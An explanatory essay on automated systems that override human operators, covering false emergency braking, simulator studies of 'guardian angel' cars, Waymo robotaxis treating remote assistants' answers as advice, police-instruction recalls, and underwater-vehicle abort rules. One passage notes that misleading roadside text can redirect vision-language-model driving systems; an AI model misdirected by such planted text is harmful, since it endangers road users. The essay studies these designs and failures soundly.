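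Heavy trucks can also brake when the road is clear. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* reports that an investigation opened in 2023 into certain Freightliner trucks involved 18 such complaints. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in a traffic lane. Truckers told regulators that a bridge's shadow or a guardrail on a bend could trigger the brakes. The complaints and recalls don't show how often false braking happens, because many drivers never report it.

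Even rare false braking can outnumber the crashes that emergency braking prevents. The United States has roughly 290 million vehicles and a little under 2 million reported rear-end crashes a year, so an average vehicle runs into the back of another about once in 150 years. If emergency braking prevents half of these crashes, it prevents about one per vehicle every 300 years. A car that braked falsely once every ten years would do so about 30 times for every crash it prevented. It would still prevent more crashes than it caused if fewer than about one in 30 false activations led to a crash.

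Whether a false alarm ends in a crash depends largely on how long the braking lasts. If the driver behind eventually brakes just as hard, the gap between the two vehicles shrinks by

the drop in speed × the following driver's reaction time.

Suppose a car at 100 km/h brakes for a false target and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react. Braking at 9 metres per second squared for one second slows the car by 9 metres per second and shrinks the gap by 13.5 metres. Braking to a standstill shrinks the gap by about 42 metres, more than many drivers leave. The car can therefore prevent most of the harm by quickly dropping the false target, as can its driver by cancelling the braking with the accelerator.

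FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false braking. The car drives over a steel plate in the road in one test and passes between two parked cars in the other. These tests will catch crude errors, but passing them is little evidence that false braking will be as rare as it should be, which is less than once in 100,000 kilometres.

### Steering against a lane change

Makoto Itoh and Toshiyuki Inagaki of the University of Tsukuba used a driving simulator to test the hard and soft protection that Inagaki and Sheridan also compared. In their scenario, the driver starts to change lanes without noticing a car alongside. The soft version makes the steering wheel harder to turn, a form of haptic shared control. In the hard version, the computer prevents the front wheels from following the steering wheel, so the car stays in its lane however far the driver turns.

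The hard version was better at preventing collisions, since a driver who has seen no danger may push harder against a stiff wheel. But if the system falsely detects a car alongside while a real obstacle is in the driver's own lane, the hard version keeps him from steering away from the obstacle.

Carmakers have chosen something closer to the soft version. New cars in the EU must have emergency lane keeping, which steers the car back when it drifts out of its lane. EU rules cap the force a driver needs to override it at 50 newtons at the rim of the wheel, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. On a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, that is a torque of 9.5 newton metres. Most adults can manage this with one hand, but it is nearly 50 times the torque at which the automation in *Linking Behaviour and Perception* released the steering, so a driver is unlikely to override lane keeping by accident.

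### The guardian angel experiment

Maurer, Erbach and colleagues (2018), in *Designing a Guardian Angel*, tested a car that gives the driver no way to cancel its interventions. They reasoned that a car with automated driving still has its sensors running when a person is driving. If the driver makes a serious mistake that the car is able to avoid, it could take over, fix the problem and hand back control. They wanted to know whether drivers would accept this, and what drivers would do with their hands and feet during the takeover.

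Twenty-four people drove a simulator built from the cockpit of a BMW 3 Series. Each experienced two overrides on separate routes, in an order that varied between participants:

- **The police car.** The driver stopped at a T-junction. As soon as he set off, a police car crossed in front of him at high speed. The simulated car braked and steered slightly to the left to avoid it.
- **The missed turn.** Shortly before a junction, the experimenters asked the driver to photograph the landscape with a phone and write a message to a friend. All 24 missed the sign telling them to turn left. At the last possible moment, the car braked hard and made the turn for them.

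The first override prevented a crash, and the second only saved the driver a detour. Half of the participants heard a double beep, played twice, as the car started braking. The other half heard a voice explain why the car was overriding them. Cameras filmed the drivers' upper bodies and feet. The footage showed behavior the simulator would not have recorded, such as a foot resting on a pedal without pressing it.

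After the encounter with the police car, 23 of the 24 participants said they wanted the safety function in their own car. The other participant had heard the beep, which made him feel that he had done something wrong when he thought he had the situation under control. Only half of the participants were willing to accept the forced turn, according to Maurer's later dissertation, *Guardian angel* (2022). One liked it because he often got lost, and another said it felt like an emergency.

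The drivers' actions during the overrides are more useful to designers than their comments. In the police car scenario, most drivers kept pressing the accelerator while the car was braking. They had just pulled away from a stop line, so most were probably still trying to pull away rather than overrule the car. A system that cancelled braking in response to any pressure on the accelerator would have let many of them drive into the police car. This is a good reason to require a new, deliberate action, such as a kick-down, to cancel the braking.

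In the missed turn scenario, drivers resisted by steering against the car and pressing the brake or the accelerator. The car was turning towards their destination, but they had not seen the sign and had no reason to expect the turn. On a real road, a system that drivers could not overpower might have made the turn safely. If drivers could only partly overpower it, the car might have ended up on neither road, like the car in the blending example that steers straight into the barrel.

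The voice made little measurable difference to drivers' workload. On a scale from 0 to 100, average workload after the police car was 39.0 with the beep and 37.8 with the voice. After the forced turn, it was 58.3 with the beep and 52.3 with the voice. With 12 people in each group, differences of this size could easily be chance. The drivers still preferred the voice, rating it more useful and more appealing in both scenarios. Eight of the 12 who heard only a beep during the forced turn disliked it because they could not tell from it what the car was doing. They looked confused or frightened afterwards, while those who heard the explanation were all smiling or laughing.

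The voice also caused a problem when the car returned control. Some drivers took their foot off the accelerator when it spoke, then sat waiting after the danger had passed. One asked if he was allowed to drive again. The car should evidently announce when it has finished, as well as explain why it has taken over. One driver accused the voice of lying when it said the car had acted to prevent an accident.

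Again, 23 of the 24 participants wanted a warning before the car took over. That conflicts with the purpose of the system, which is to act when there is no time for a warning. When there is time, the driver could usually avoid the danger without the system's help.

### Why 23 became eight

At the end of the session, Maurer and colleagues asked open questions about autonomy, trust and responsibility. This time only eight participants were willing to hand over control in critical situations. Ten were undecided or said it would depend on the situation, and six wanted to drive without automation. Maurer and colleagues take the contrast with the earlier 23 as a sign that people's views are unsettled.

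The contrast is real, but the two questions differed. The first was whether people wanted a function they had just seen prevent a crash. The second was what makes a system trustworthy and whether trusting a machine differs from trusting a person, and the researchers sorted the free-form answers into categories. Someone can want a car that brakes for a speeding police car and still be unwilling to make it responsible for every emergency. All the participants had also been through the forced turn by then, which may have made some warier.

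Fourteen participants said they would not use such a system again if it behaved erratically, two said they would, and eight gave no clear answer. An F-16 pilot similarly predicted that one false fly-up would make pilots switch off Auto GCAS. People may tolerate more errors than they predict, since many drivers keep using emergency braking after a false alarm. But if even half of the 14 meant what they said, a false override could leave a driver without the system's protection for as long as he owned the car.

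The experiment could not test this, because the intervention always worked. The car never braked for a police car that was not there. The sample was also small and unusual. All the participants came from one university or from Bosch, which makes driver assistance systems. Twenty were under 40, and all but one reported a high or very high affinity for technology. The result of 23 out of 24 therefore shows that such people like a successful rescue immediately after experiencing it in a simulator.

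Wintersberger, Green and Riener predicted in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?* that drivers would reject this kind of "paternalism", whether the car took control because the driver was ill, exhausted, drunk or aggressive, or because a crash was imminent. They offered no data, and their prediction looks wrong for imminent crashes. It may still be right for aggressive drivers, who do not think they are making a mistake.

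### Deciding when to override another driver

People tend to overrate their own driving, so asking them when a car should override them may give poor answers. Maurer, Scatturin and Rukzio (2019), in *Playing Guardian Angel*, avoided this problem by putting 25 people in the car's position. Participants watched a simulated driver in a 15-level computer game and could press a button to hand control to the automation. They earned a point for each second they left the driver in control, and a leader board hung in the room. The display showed the speed limit, the weather, the surrounding traffic and whether the driver was attentive, distracted or tired.

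Afterwards, the participants said in which situations they would want a car to override them:

| Situation | Overrode the driver in the game | Wanted it for themselves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving the road | 25 | 25 |
| Changing lanes with a car in the blind spot | 24 | 24 |
| Following too closely while tired or distracted | 25 (tired) | 21 |
| Following too closely on purpose | 23 | 10 |
| Driving very fast on a motorway in good weather | 0 | 1 |

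People wanted a car to treat them as they had treated the other driver when a crash was imminent, but not when the risk was deliberate. Nearly everyone took control from a driver who was following too closely on purpose, but only ten wanted a car to do the same to them. Similarly, 15 people wanted a car to intervene if they were speeding by accident, but only six if they were speeding on purpose. This fits Inagaki and Sheridan's suggestion that people resist a machine that stops them from doing what they want.

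One contradiction that Maurer and colleagues report is weaker than it looks. They were surprised that all 25 people in the game intervened when the driver was going much too slowly, although only one wanted this for himself. But only two of them intervened before another car had come up close behind, and the questionnaire item about their own preferences covered only driving slowly.

The scoring also affected the results. The two players who did nothing about deliberate tailgating finished first and second on the leader board, so they may have seen the danger and decided that the points were worth the risk. They did not know that no crash could happen in those levels. Some players also switched the automation on and off repeatedly to keep earning points, which made the length of their interventions useless as data.

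All 25 participants wanted a guardian angel in their own car, and 21 wanted it to be highly certain of the danger before it acted. The other four would accept less certainty, though one of them, in effect applying the threshold rule, would do so only if the intervention itself added almost no risk. Many participants also asked for an off switch or adjustable settings, such as how far above the speed limit they could drive before the car reacted.

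A final simulator study in Maurer's dissertation tested the system in situations taken from the game. Drivers again accepted it in dangerous situations. In less critical ones, their acceptance depended on how they rated their own driving and was linked to how aggressively they drove. If the aggressive drivers were less willing to accept the system, as seems likely, an off switch would leave many of the people most likely to need it without it.

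## Robotaxis that treat remote human guidance as advice

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers with no driver on board to override it. When its software cannot work out how to proceed, it can contact a remote assistant, who looks at the scene through the car's cameras and answers a question or suggests a path. The assistant is the closest thing the car has to an operator, but robotaxis run by Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, can ignore the assistant's answer.

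### How a Waymo car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes the procedure, and Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds details that the company published while Congress was questioning its use of remote staff:

1. The car meets something it cannot interpret with confidence, such as traffic cones in an unusual pattern, and sends a request. Assistants do not watch the cars continuously.
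2. An assistant looks at live video from the car and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the situation arose.
3. The assistant responds. Often this means answering a question, such as which lane the cones are meant to close. The assistant can also ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.
4. The car keeps monitoring the road while it waits, and may solve the problem before the answer arrives.
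5. The software weighs the answer against its own information and decides whether to use it. It may stop instead. If it cannot get going again, Waymo may send a crew to drive the car away.

For example, if a truck needs to get past on a narrow street, an assistant can guide the car over a private driveway, which it would normally avoid.

If the car refuses the advice or reroutes, the remote assistant cannot cancel that decision and can only send more advice or call the roadside crew.

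In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is enough only if few cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an assistant, and the company said a surge of these requests caused a backlog. Some cars waited in the middle of junctions. If 1,000 cars sent requests at the same moment and each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants would need more than seven minutes to handle them all.

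Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars request help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven American developers of driverless vehicles, and all seven declined to answer, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by his office.

### Advice and remote driving

In remote driving, also called teleoperation, a person steers, brakes and accelerates the car over a network connection. Markey's report and the companies' statements give this picture for 2026:

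| Company | What remote staff do | Reported one-way delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | Advise | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Advise | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Advise | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
| Nuro | Advise | 200 ms |
| Motional | Advise | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Aurora | Advise | Not given |
| Tesla | Advise, and drive as a last resort | Not given |

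Tesla's remote staff can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, or at up to 10 mph if the car's software grants them access, TechSpot reports. The software therefore partly determines how much control the person gets. Waymo's staff could also move a stopped car in rare circumstances, but the company told Markey that they had never done so on American roads, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). In China, Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide use remote driving, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes.

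Network delay is one reason to prefer advice to remote driving. With a delay of 150 milliseconds each way, a remote driver sees the road 0.15 seconds late, and the car receives each command 0.15 seconds after it is sent. At 35 mph, the car travels nearly 5 metres during the combined delay, or about 8 metres if the driver is abroad, and it travels further while the driver reacts. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, the car travels about 2 metres during a total delay of half a second.

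Markey's office considers delay dangerous for remote advice too, because an emergency can develop in tenths of a second. This concern seems weaker, because an assistant needs several seconds to read a question and study the scene. Even over a perfect connection, that would be too slow for such an emergency, so the car has to brake for a child in the road by itself.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless-car safety, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that remote assistants are drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. He has a point when a car is standing still and a single answer determines whether it moves, because the assistant makes the judgement that a driver would otherwise make, even without touching the steering.

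### When the assistant was wrong

One of the first public examples came from Chandler, Arizona, in May 2021. A Waymo car carrying a passenger stopped at a turn where cones closed off a lane. It blocked traffic, and at one point drove off as a roadside crew arrived to collect it. Waymo said that the car had requested help and that incorrect guidance from remote staff had made it harder for the car to resume its route. The company did not publish the guidance, so it is unclear which of the car's movements resulted from it.

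In San Francisco in January 2024, a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote assistant wrongly told it to proceed. A moped rider entering the junction lost control and fell, although the car did not hit the moped.

The US National Transportation Safety Board published preliminary findings on the best-documented case in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, but nobody was hurt.

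The car responded correctly at first, then changed its response on the assistant's advice. Markey's office cites the case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or was looking at old information. Neither explanation seems likely. Waymo's assistants without American licences work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The delay from there is typically a fraction of a second, which is too short to matter when a bus is standing still with its lights flashing. The NTSB has not yet said why the assistant answered "No".

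It is easier to see why the car accepted the answer. Software can reject advice that contradicts what it has clearly detected, such as a path through a parked van. It has much less basis for rejecting an answer to a question it asked because it was unsure. Suppose, for illustration, that the car thinks there is a 50% chance that the bus's signals are active, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

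(0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 1%.

That chance is still too high under the threshold rule if passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, because the car should then move only when the chance is below about 0.1%. It should stay where it is and ask someone else. A second "No" from an assistant who judged the scene independently would bring the chance down to about 0.01%. But two people looking at the same unclear video could make the same mistake, much as two frozen sensors gave matching wrong readings on Lufthansa 1829.

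Assistants can also help after a collision. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, an assistant called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb, which it followed, according to the NTSB. The child reported minor injuries.

### School buses passed without bad advice

Waymo's cars had been passing school buses for months before the wrong answer in Austin. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report of one such incident in Atlanta. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December. Its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025), gives a cause that does not involve remote staff.

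Waymo's software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault. By 17 November 2025 it had updated every affected car so that clearing the way no longer took priority over staying stopped.

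The update did not end the incidents. The NTSB is also investigating an event on 25 March 2026 in which a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The same article reports Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March. NHTSA has not reached a finding, and it is not known how many of the later cases involved a wrong answer from a remote assistant.

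### Instructions from police, firefighters and road crews

People outside the car, such as police officers, also give it instructions. An officer is not a robotaxi's operator, so a car that fails to follow an officer's signal is not strictly overriding its operator, but drivers are legally expected to obey. A car refuses an instruction only if its software recognises it and then does something else. If the software mistook an officer's signal for ordinary arm movements, engineers would need to improve its perception. If it recognised the signal but ranked another goal above it, they would need to change its priorities.

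On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol (CHP) officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 near San Francisco, weaving patrol cars across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back so that crews could clear debris. Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, describes a passenger's video in which a Waymo car edges towards a gap beside the patrol cars and hesitates, and a cruiser swerves into its path. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the car also drove briefly on the shoulder.

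Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that, according to the CHP, the car ultimately complied and stayed behind the break. This does not show that the software recognised the order, because a car unable to identify traffic breaks would also stop for a cruiser across its path. The car more likely tried to pass because its software failed to recognise the manoeuvre, but the video does not rule out that the software identified the police cars and still classified passing as safe. Waymo's logs could settle this and show whether the car requested help from a remote assistant, which neither the company nor the police has made public.

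A human driver may not recognise a traffic break either. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls being confused by his first one, but he slowed down and stayed back because police cars were swerving in front of him with their lights on. A robotaxi could do the same without understanding the manoeuvre, since waiting behind a police car usually delays it by only a few minutes.

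### The freeway ban and the November recalls

About a week after the traffic break, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. It called the company's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety", mainly because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. Three cars had driven into closed areas in Burlingame, south of San Francisco, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide on 18 November but continued its service on ordinary streets. It filed two recalls the next day.

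The first recall concerns closed freeway lanes and covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Rivers reports that the filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. If the fleet was still driving at least the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February, the rate was at most about one incident per two million miles. The rate on freeways alone must be higher, because the mileage includes city streets. Waymo had no permanent fix in November, so the remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Even a low rate can justify such a ban when the people in a closed lane are on foot and expect no traffic.

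Waymo had already recalled its cars in July for a similar fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the filing for that recall, says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. It doesn't specify whether the cars missed the closure or detected it and gave something else priority. Swerving into a closed lane to avoid a hazard may even be the right choice if the lane is empty and the hazard is real. The public accounts of the November incidents don't separate the two causes either.

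The second recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision on 8 May 2026, which AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes from the filing. A Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms that the car followed the officer's directions before it lost sight of him.

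The car clearly recognised the order and obeyed it at first, but wrongly treated it as lasting only while the officer was visible. A human driver remembers the officer's raised hand and waits to be waved on. Software can do the same by keeping a stop signal in force until somebody cancels it. If the officer leaves without waving the car on, the software needs another way to clear the signal, such as asking a remote assistant. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, the day of the traffic break on Interstate 280.

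### Giving emergency services a direct line

Officers have few options when a robotaxi does not respond to their directions. In January 2023, firefighters in San Francisco had to break the front window of a Cruise robotaxi to stop it from driving towards their hoses. Cruise, a General Motors company, has since closed its robotaxi service. At Waymo, a remote assistant does not automatically know about such a scene, because the car initiates contact. After a shooting in Austin, Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) pointed to the limits of remote supervision when the public needs somebody to intervene urgently. Waymo does have a separate team in the United States that works with emergency responders.

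California has tried to give emergency staff a more reliable way to direct driverless cars than hand signals. Under Assembly Bill 1777, whose main requirements took effect on 1 July 2026, the cars must carry a two-way voice link so that staff beside the car can speak to a person at the company. Officials can also electronically notify the company to keep its cars out of an area, and it must direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. Police can issue the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

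An electronic notice avoids the need to interpret gestures, and suits a fire or crime scene that stays in place for an hour. It would have been less useful on Interstate 280, because a traffic break moving at 30 mph covers a mile in two minutes, and the closed area would have moved before the company had to act. The CHP also said it had not been in touch with Waymo about the incident. Patrol cars could instead broadcast a signed digital message directly to nearby vehicles, but every developer and police force would have to adopt the same system.

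A direct channel would also help a car establish who is giving the order. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer. Researchers have shown that misleading text on a roadside sign can change the decisions of driving systems based on vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. A car that became better at following instructions but not at checking their source would be easier for a stranger to misdirect.

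## Underwater vehicles and ships

An underwater vehicle often cannot contact a person for help, whereas a robotaxi can send a scene it cannot interpret to a remote assistant. Sea water absorbs most radio signals within a few metres, so submerged vehicles communicate by sound, which travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second. A message from a vehicle 10 kilometres from its ship takes nearly seven seconds to arrive, and the reply takes just as long. Acoustic links also carry little data. At 1,000 bits per second, an illustrative rate for that distance, a 100-kilobyte photograph would take more than 13 minutes to send.

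Remotely operated vehicles (ROVs) avoid this problem with a tether, which carries video to a pilot on the ship and the pilot's commands back to the vehicle. An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) has no tether and follows a plan that a mission planner loaded before the dive. Nobody steers it, so it overrides its operator by departing from the plan, and the planner may not find out until it surfaces.

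### Vehicles on a tether

Many ROVs can hold their depth or heading while the pilot does something else. This is not an override if the pilot regains control as soon as he moves the joystick. An ROV would override its pilot if it cut its thrust as he steered it towards a pipeline, or prevented him from taking it under a beam that could trap the tether.

The tether makes a safe action harder to find for an ROV than for a drone, which can usually hover. If the ROV holds still in a current, slack cable may drift around a structure, and if it backs out, it may pull a loop tight. To choose well, the software would have to estimate the positions of both the cable and the vehicle.

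There is little evidence on how such overrides would work in practice. Reports of tangled and damaged ROVs are common but mostly anecdotal, and researchers have studied the pilots of underwater vehicles much less than drone pilots. Trials like those with the wheelchair and the racing simulator seem to be rare for ROVs, and the wheelchair and simulator results may not apply to a pilot working in a current with poor visibility.

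Mirsky's only underwater example of a vehicle that can override its operator is doubtful. She cites *Intelligent Disobedience* (Somasundaram, Kiselev and Loutfi, 2023), a four-page conference paper whose subtitle refers to preventing failures that people cause in "robot teleoperation". The title doesn't mention an underwater vehicle or a sea trial, and neither do the titles of the two companion papers from the same year listed on the lead author's Örebro University staff page, *Kavyaa Somasundaram*. Mirsky also cites the paper for the more general case of a remotely controlled robot that detects an obstacle its operator has missed. That could happen under water, but the citation is weak support for the claim that underwater vehicles already override people. Untethered vehicles provide better examples.

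### Two computers in one vehicle

Many AUVs have one computer to control the vehicle and another to run the mission. The manufacturer supplies the vehicle controller, which moves the fins and propeller. Researchers often add the mission computer, which decides where to go. Engineers call this the front-seat and back-seat arrangement, because the mission computer gives directions like a passenger in a taxi. A typical division of work is this:

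1. The mission computer sends the vehicle controller a heading, a speed and a depth, and updates them as the mission proceeds.
2. The vehicle controller compares them with its own limits, such as a maximum depth, a minimum height above the seabed and a boundary on the map.
3. If the command is within the limits, the vehicle controller carries it out. If not, it may go only as far as the limit allows or reject the command altogether.
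4. If the vehicle breaks a limit anyway, or the mission computer stops sending commands, the vehicle controller ends the mission.

This is a form of run-time assurance, with the mission computer in the position of the F-16 pilot. It lets researchers test new mission software with little risk of losing the vehicle. The vehicle controller overrides a person only if the command it rejects came from the planner's instructions. If the mission computer chose the depth itself, the controller is overriding another program.

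The limits protect the vehicle only if it can still stay within them. Suppose an AUV is travelling at 1.5 metres per second, 30 metres above the bottom, when the seabed starts to rise at 30°. If the vehicle can climb at no more than 20°, its height above the bottom shrinks by 0.3 metres per second even if it starts climbing at once, and it hits the slope after about 100 seconds. A sonar that measures only the distance straight down gives no warning of the slope. The vehicle controller needs to detect the slope ahead and turn away while there is room. Auto GCAS checks the aircraft's escape path as well as its height for the same reason.

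### When an abort helps and when it harms

An AUV's usual last resort is to stop and surface. Most are slightly buoyant or can drop a weight, so they float up even without power, and at the surface they can use radio and satellite navigation. Common triggers include a leak, a low battery, excessive depth and a mission that has run too long.

In open water, an abort is a cheap mistake. Say that a false abort wastes half a day of a ship that costs $50,000 a day, and that a missed one loses a $3 million vehicle. Under the threshold rule, the vehicle should surface once the probability of losing it exceeds

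25,000 / (25,000 + 3,000,000) ≈ 0.8%.

Under an ice shelf, the same abort may pin the vehicle against the ice, where nobody can reach it. *F* is then about as large as *M*, and the threshold rises to about 50%. An abort rule that is sensible in open water can therefore destroy a vehicle under ice, where it is usually better for the vehicle to return the way it came. In February 2005 the British vehicle Autosub2 failed to return from under the Fimbul ice shelf in Antarctica. The inquiry considered an unwanted abort among the possible explanations but could not determine the cause.

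A better-documented abort took place in April 2014, during the search for Malaysia Airlines Flight 370. Searchers sent a Bluefin-21 AUV to scan the floor of the Indian Ocean with sonar, with instructions to stay about 30 metres above the seabed and go no deeper than 4,500 metres. According to the Australian centre that coordinated the search, the vehicle exceeded its depth limit about six hours into its first mission, and a built-in safety feature returned it to the surface. It was undamaged, but the search lost most of a day's scanning.

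The planners had in effect given two conflicting orders, because the water was deeper than the charts indicated. The vehicle followed the seabed until it was too deep, then obeyed its depth limit and aborted the dive. The operators later accepted a small extra risk and allowed it to go deeper, and it survived dives to about 4,700 metres, so the first abort was probably a false override. The rule was still reasonable, because a depth limit needs some margin, and any margin will stop a few dives that would have ended well. The rule also left the decision to accept more risk with people who could consult the manufacturer.

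A long record from a single vehicle is better evidence of how often abort rules go wrong than one dive is. For *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, Thierauf and Scheutz reviewed reports from about 450 deployments of the AUV Sentry and classified the failures by cause, condition and effect. They argue that good design is not enough because some failures are inevitable, so the robot's control software also has to identify the kind of disturbance it faces.

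A simple depth limit detects that a vehicle is too deep, but not why. A vehicle that is too deep because the seabed has dropped away could climb 100 metres and continue over shallower ground, while one that is flooding should surface immediately. Bluefin-21 was in the first situation but responded as if it were in the second. Reports like Sentry's might also show what share of aborts were necessary, if someone sorted them for that purpose.

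### Changing the plan instead of abandoning it

Sheridan and Verplank wanted people to keep doing the higher-level planning of undersea work. Since then, researchers have moved some of that planning into the vehicle, partly because a vehicle that surfaces whenever its plan fails wastes the rest of the dive.

In March 2015 a group led by Brian Williams at MIT tested a planning system off Western Australia on an underwater glider, a slow vehicle that moves by changing its buoyancy. The researchers gave the system goals and priorities instead of a fixed list of positions. Its parts had roles like those of a ship's officers, with one choosing which goals to pursue, another working out the route, and a third dealing with faults. Several other underwater vehicles were working in the same area. If one took longer than expected, the glider could reorder its goals and stay where it was to avoid a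 collision.

This is rerouting, because the glider still pursued the planner's goals. The demonstration involved other vehicles and had no controlled comparison with a fixed plan, so it doesn't show how much more the glider achieved by replanning.

Replanning can produce results the planner did not want even when the software works perfectly. Suppose a planner gives three sites these scores:

| Site | Value | Time needed |
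| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 4 hours |
| B | 6 | 2 hours |
| C | 5 | 2 hours |

The plan is to visit sites A, B and C in eight hours, but a strong current leaves enough battery for only four hours. Visiting B and C scores 11 and visiting A scores 10, so the software skips A, the most valuable site. A planner who wanted A visited in all circumstances should have made it a requirement. People tend to discover such omissions only when the vehicle comes back, whereas a driver or pilot who disagrees with the machine can at least object at the time.

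Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory have gone further, with software that can adopt a goal nobody listed. They call the approach goal-driven autonomy, and it has four steps:

1. The vehicle predicts what it should observe if the mission is going to plan, and notices when the observations differ.
2. It looks for an explanation.
3. It forms a new goal that would deal with the explanation.
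4. It decides whether to pursue the new goal, the old one or both.

For example, an AUV mapping the seabed might detect the sound of an unexpected ship, infer that the ship will cross its survey lines, and adopt the goal of keeping clear until the ship has passed. A wrong explanation in step 2 could lead to a false override that is hard to detect, because the vehicle would be responding sensibly to something that had not happened. Much of the published testing has been in simulation.

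Mirsky cites two of the laboratory's papers when she discusses machines that adapt to human values as they run. Such adaptation is much more ambitious than anything an AUV needs. The vehicle's goal is the survey its planner wants, and the software only has to choose which of the remaining options serves that goal best.

Don Brutzman and colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, take nearly the opposite approach, and have people decide on departures from the plan before the vehicle leaves. They write mission orders that both naval officers and computers can read. Each order is a series of goals, each with constraints, such as an area the vehicle must not enter or an action that needs a person's permission. A goal can end in success, failure, or an exception, which means that the vehicle could not continue without breaking a constraint. The orders specify what to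 do next in each case.

The vehicle does not need to understand why a constraint exists, and the person who approved the orders remains responsible for them. People can also check the orders before the dive by following every branch. With three possible outcomes per goal, a mission of five goals has at most 243 complete paths (3⁵). A team could read through all of these, but a mission of ten goals has up to 59,049, too many to check without a computer.

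Orders like these might have saved most of Bluefin-21's first dive. The planners could have told the vehicle to turn back towards shallower water and keep scanning if the seabed dropped below 4,500 metres. But the method depends on planners foreseeing the problem. Brutzman and colleagues have tested their missions largely in simulation, where the designers also choose what goes wrong. A vehicle at sea may meet a problem that fits none of the branches, and then it needs either an abort rule or something like the Naval Research Laboratory's software.

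### Collision avoidance on ships

A ship on the surface has radio and satellite links, so a person ashore can steer it or supervise its software. Collision-avoidance systems for such ships generally work in these steps:

1. Radar, cameras and the identification signals that other ships broadcast provide each ship's position, course and speed.
2. The software calculates how close each ship will come, and when.
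3. It classifies each encounter under the international collision regulations, known as COLREG. When two powered ships cross, for example, the one with the other on its right, or starboard, side must give way.
4. If a ship will pass too close, the software simulates a few dozen changes of course and speed and chooses the safest that follows the rules.
5. It recommends the change to the operator or sends it to the autopilot.

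For step 2, let **r** be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and **v** its relative velocity. If neither ship turns, they are closest after a time

*t* = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²,

and the distance between them is then |**r** + **v***t*|. Suppose a remotely operated ship is heading north at 15 knots. Another, 4 nautical miles to the east and 4 to the north, is heading west at the same speed. They will collide in 16 minutes.

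If the remotely operated ship turned 30° to starboard now, it would pass behind the other ship, about 1.5 nautical miles clear. A 30° turn to port would leave the same distance but take it across the other ship's bow. The rules favour the starboard turn because a ship that gives way should avoid crossing ahead of the other if it can.

If the operator orders a turn to port and the software orders one to starboard, an equal blend of the two commands keeps the ship on its collision course, as in the example of the car and the barrel. The system therefore needs to follow one command or the other. Designers can let the software override the operator until the operator deliberately cancels its command, or let it act only if the operator has done nothing. The second arrangement is closer to Auto GCAS.

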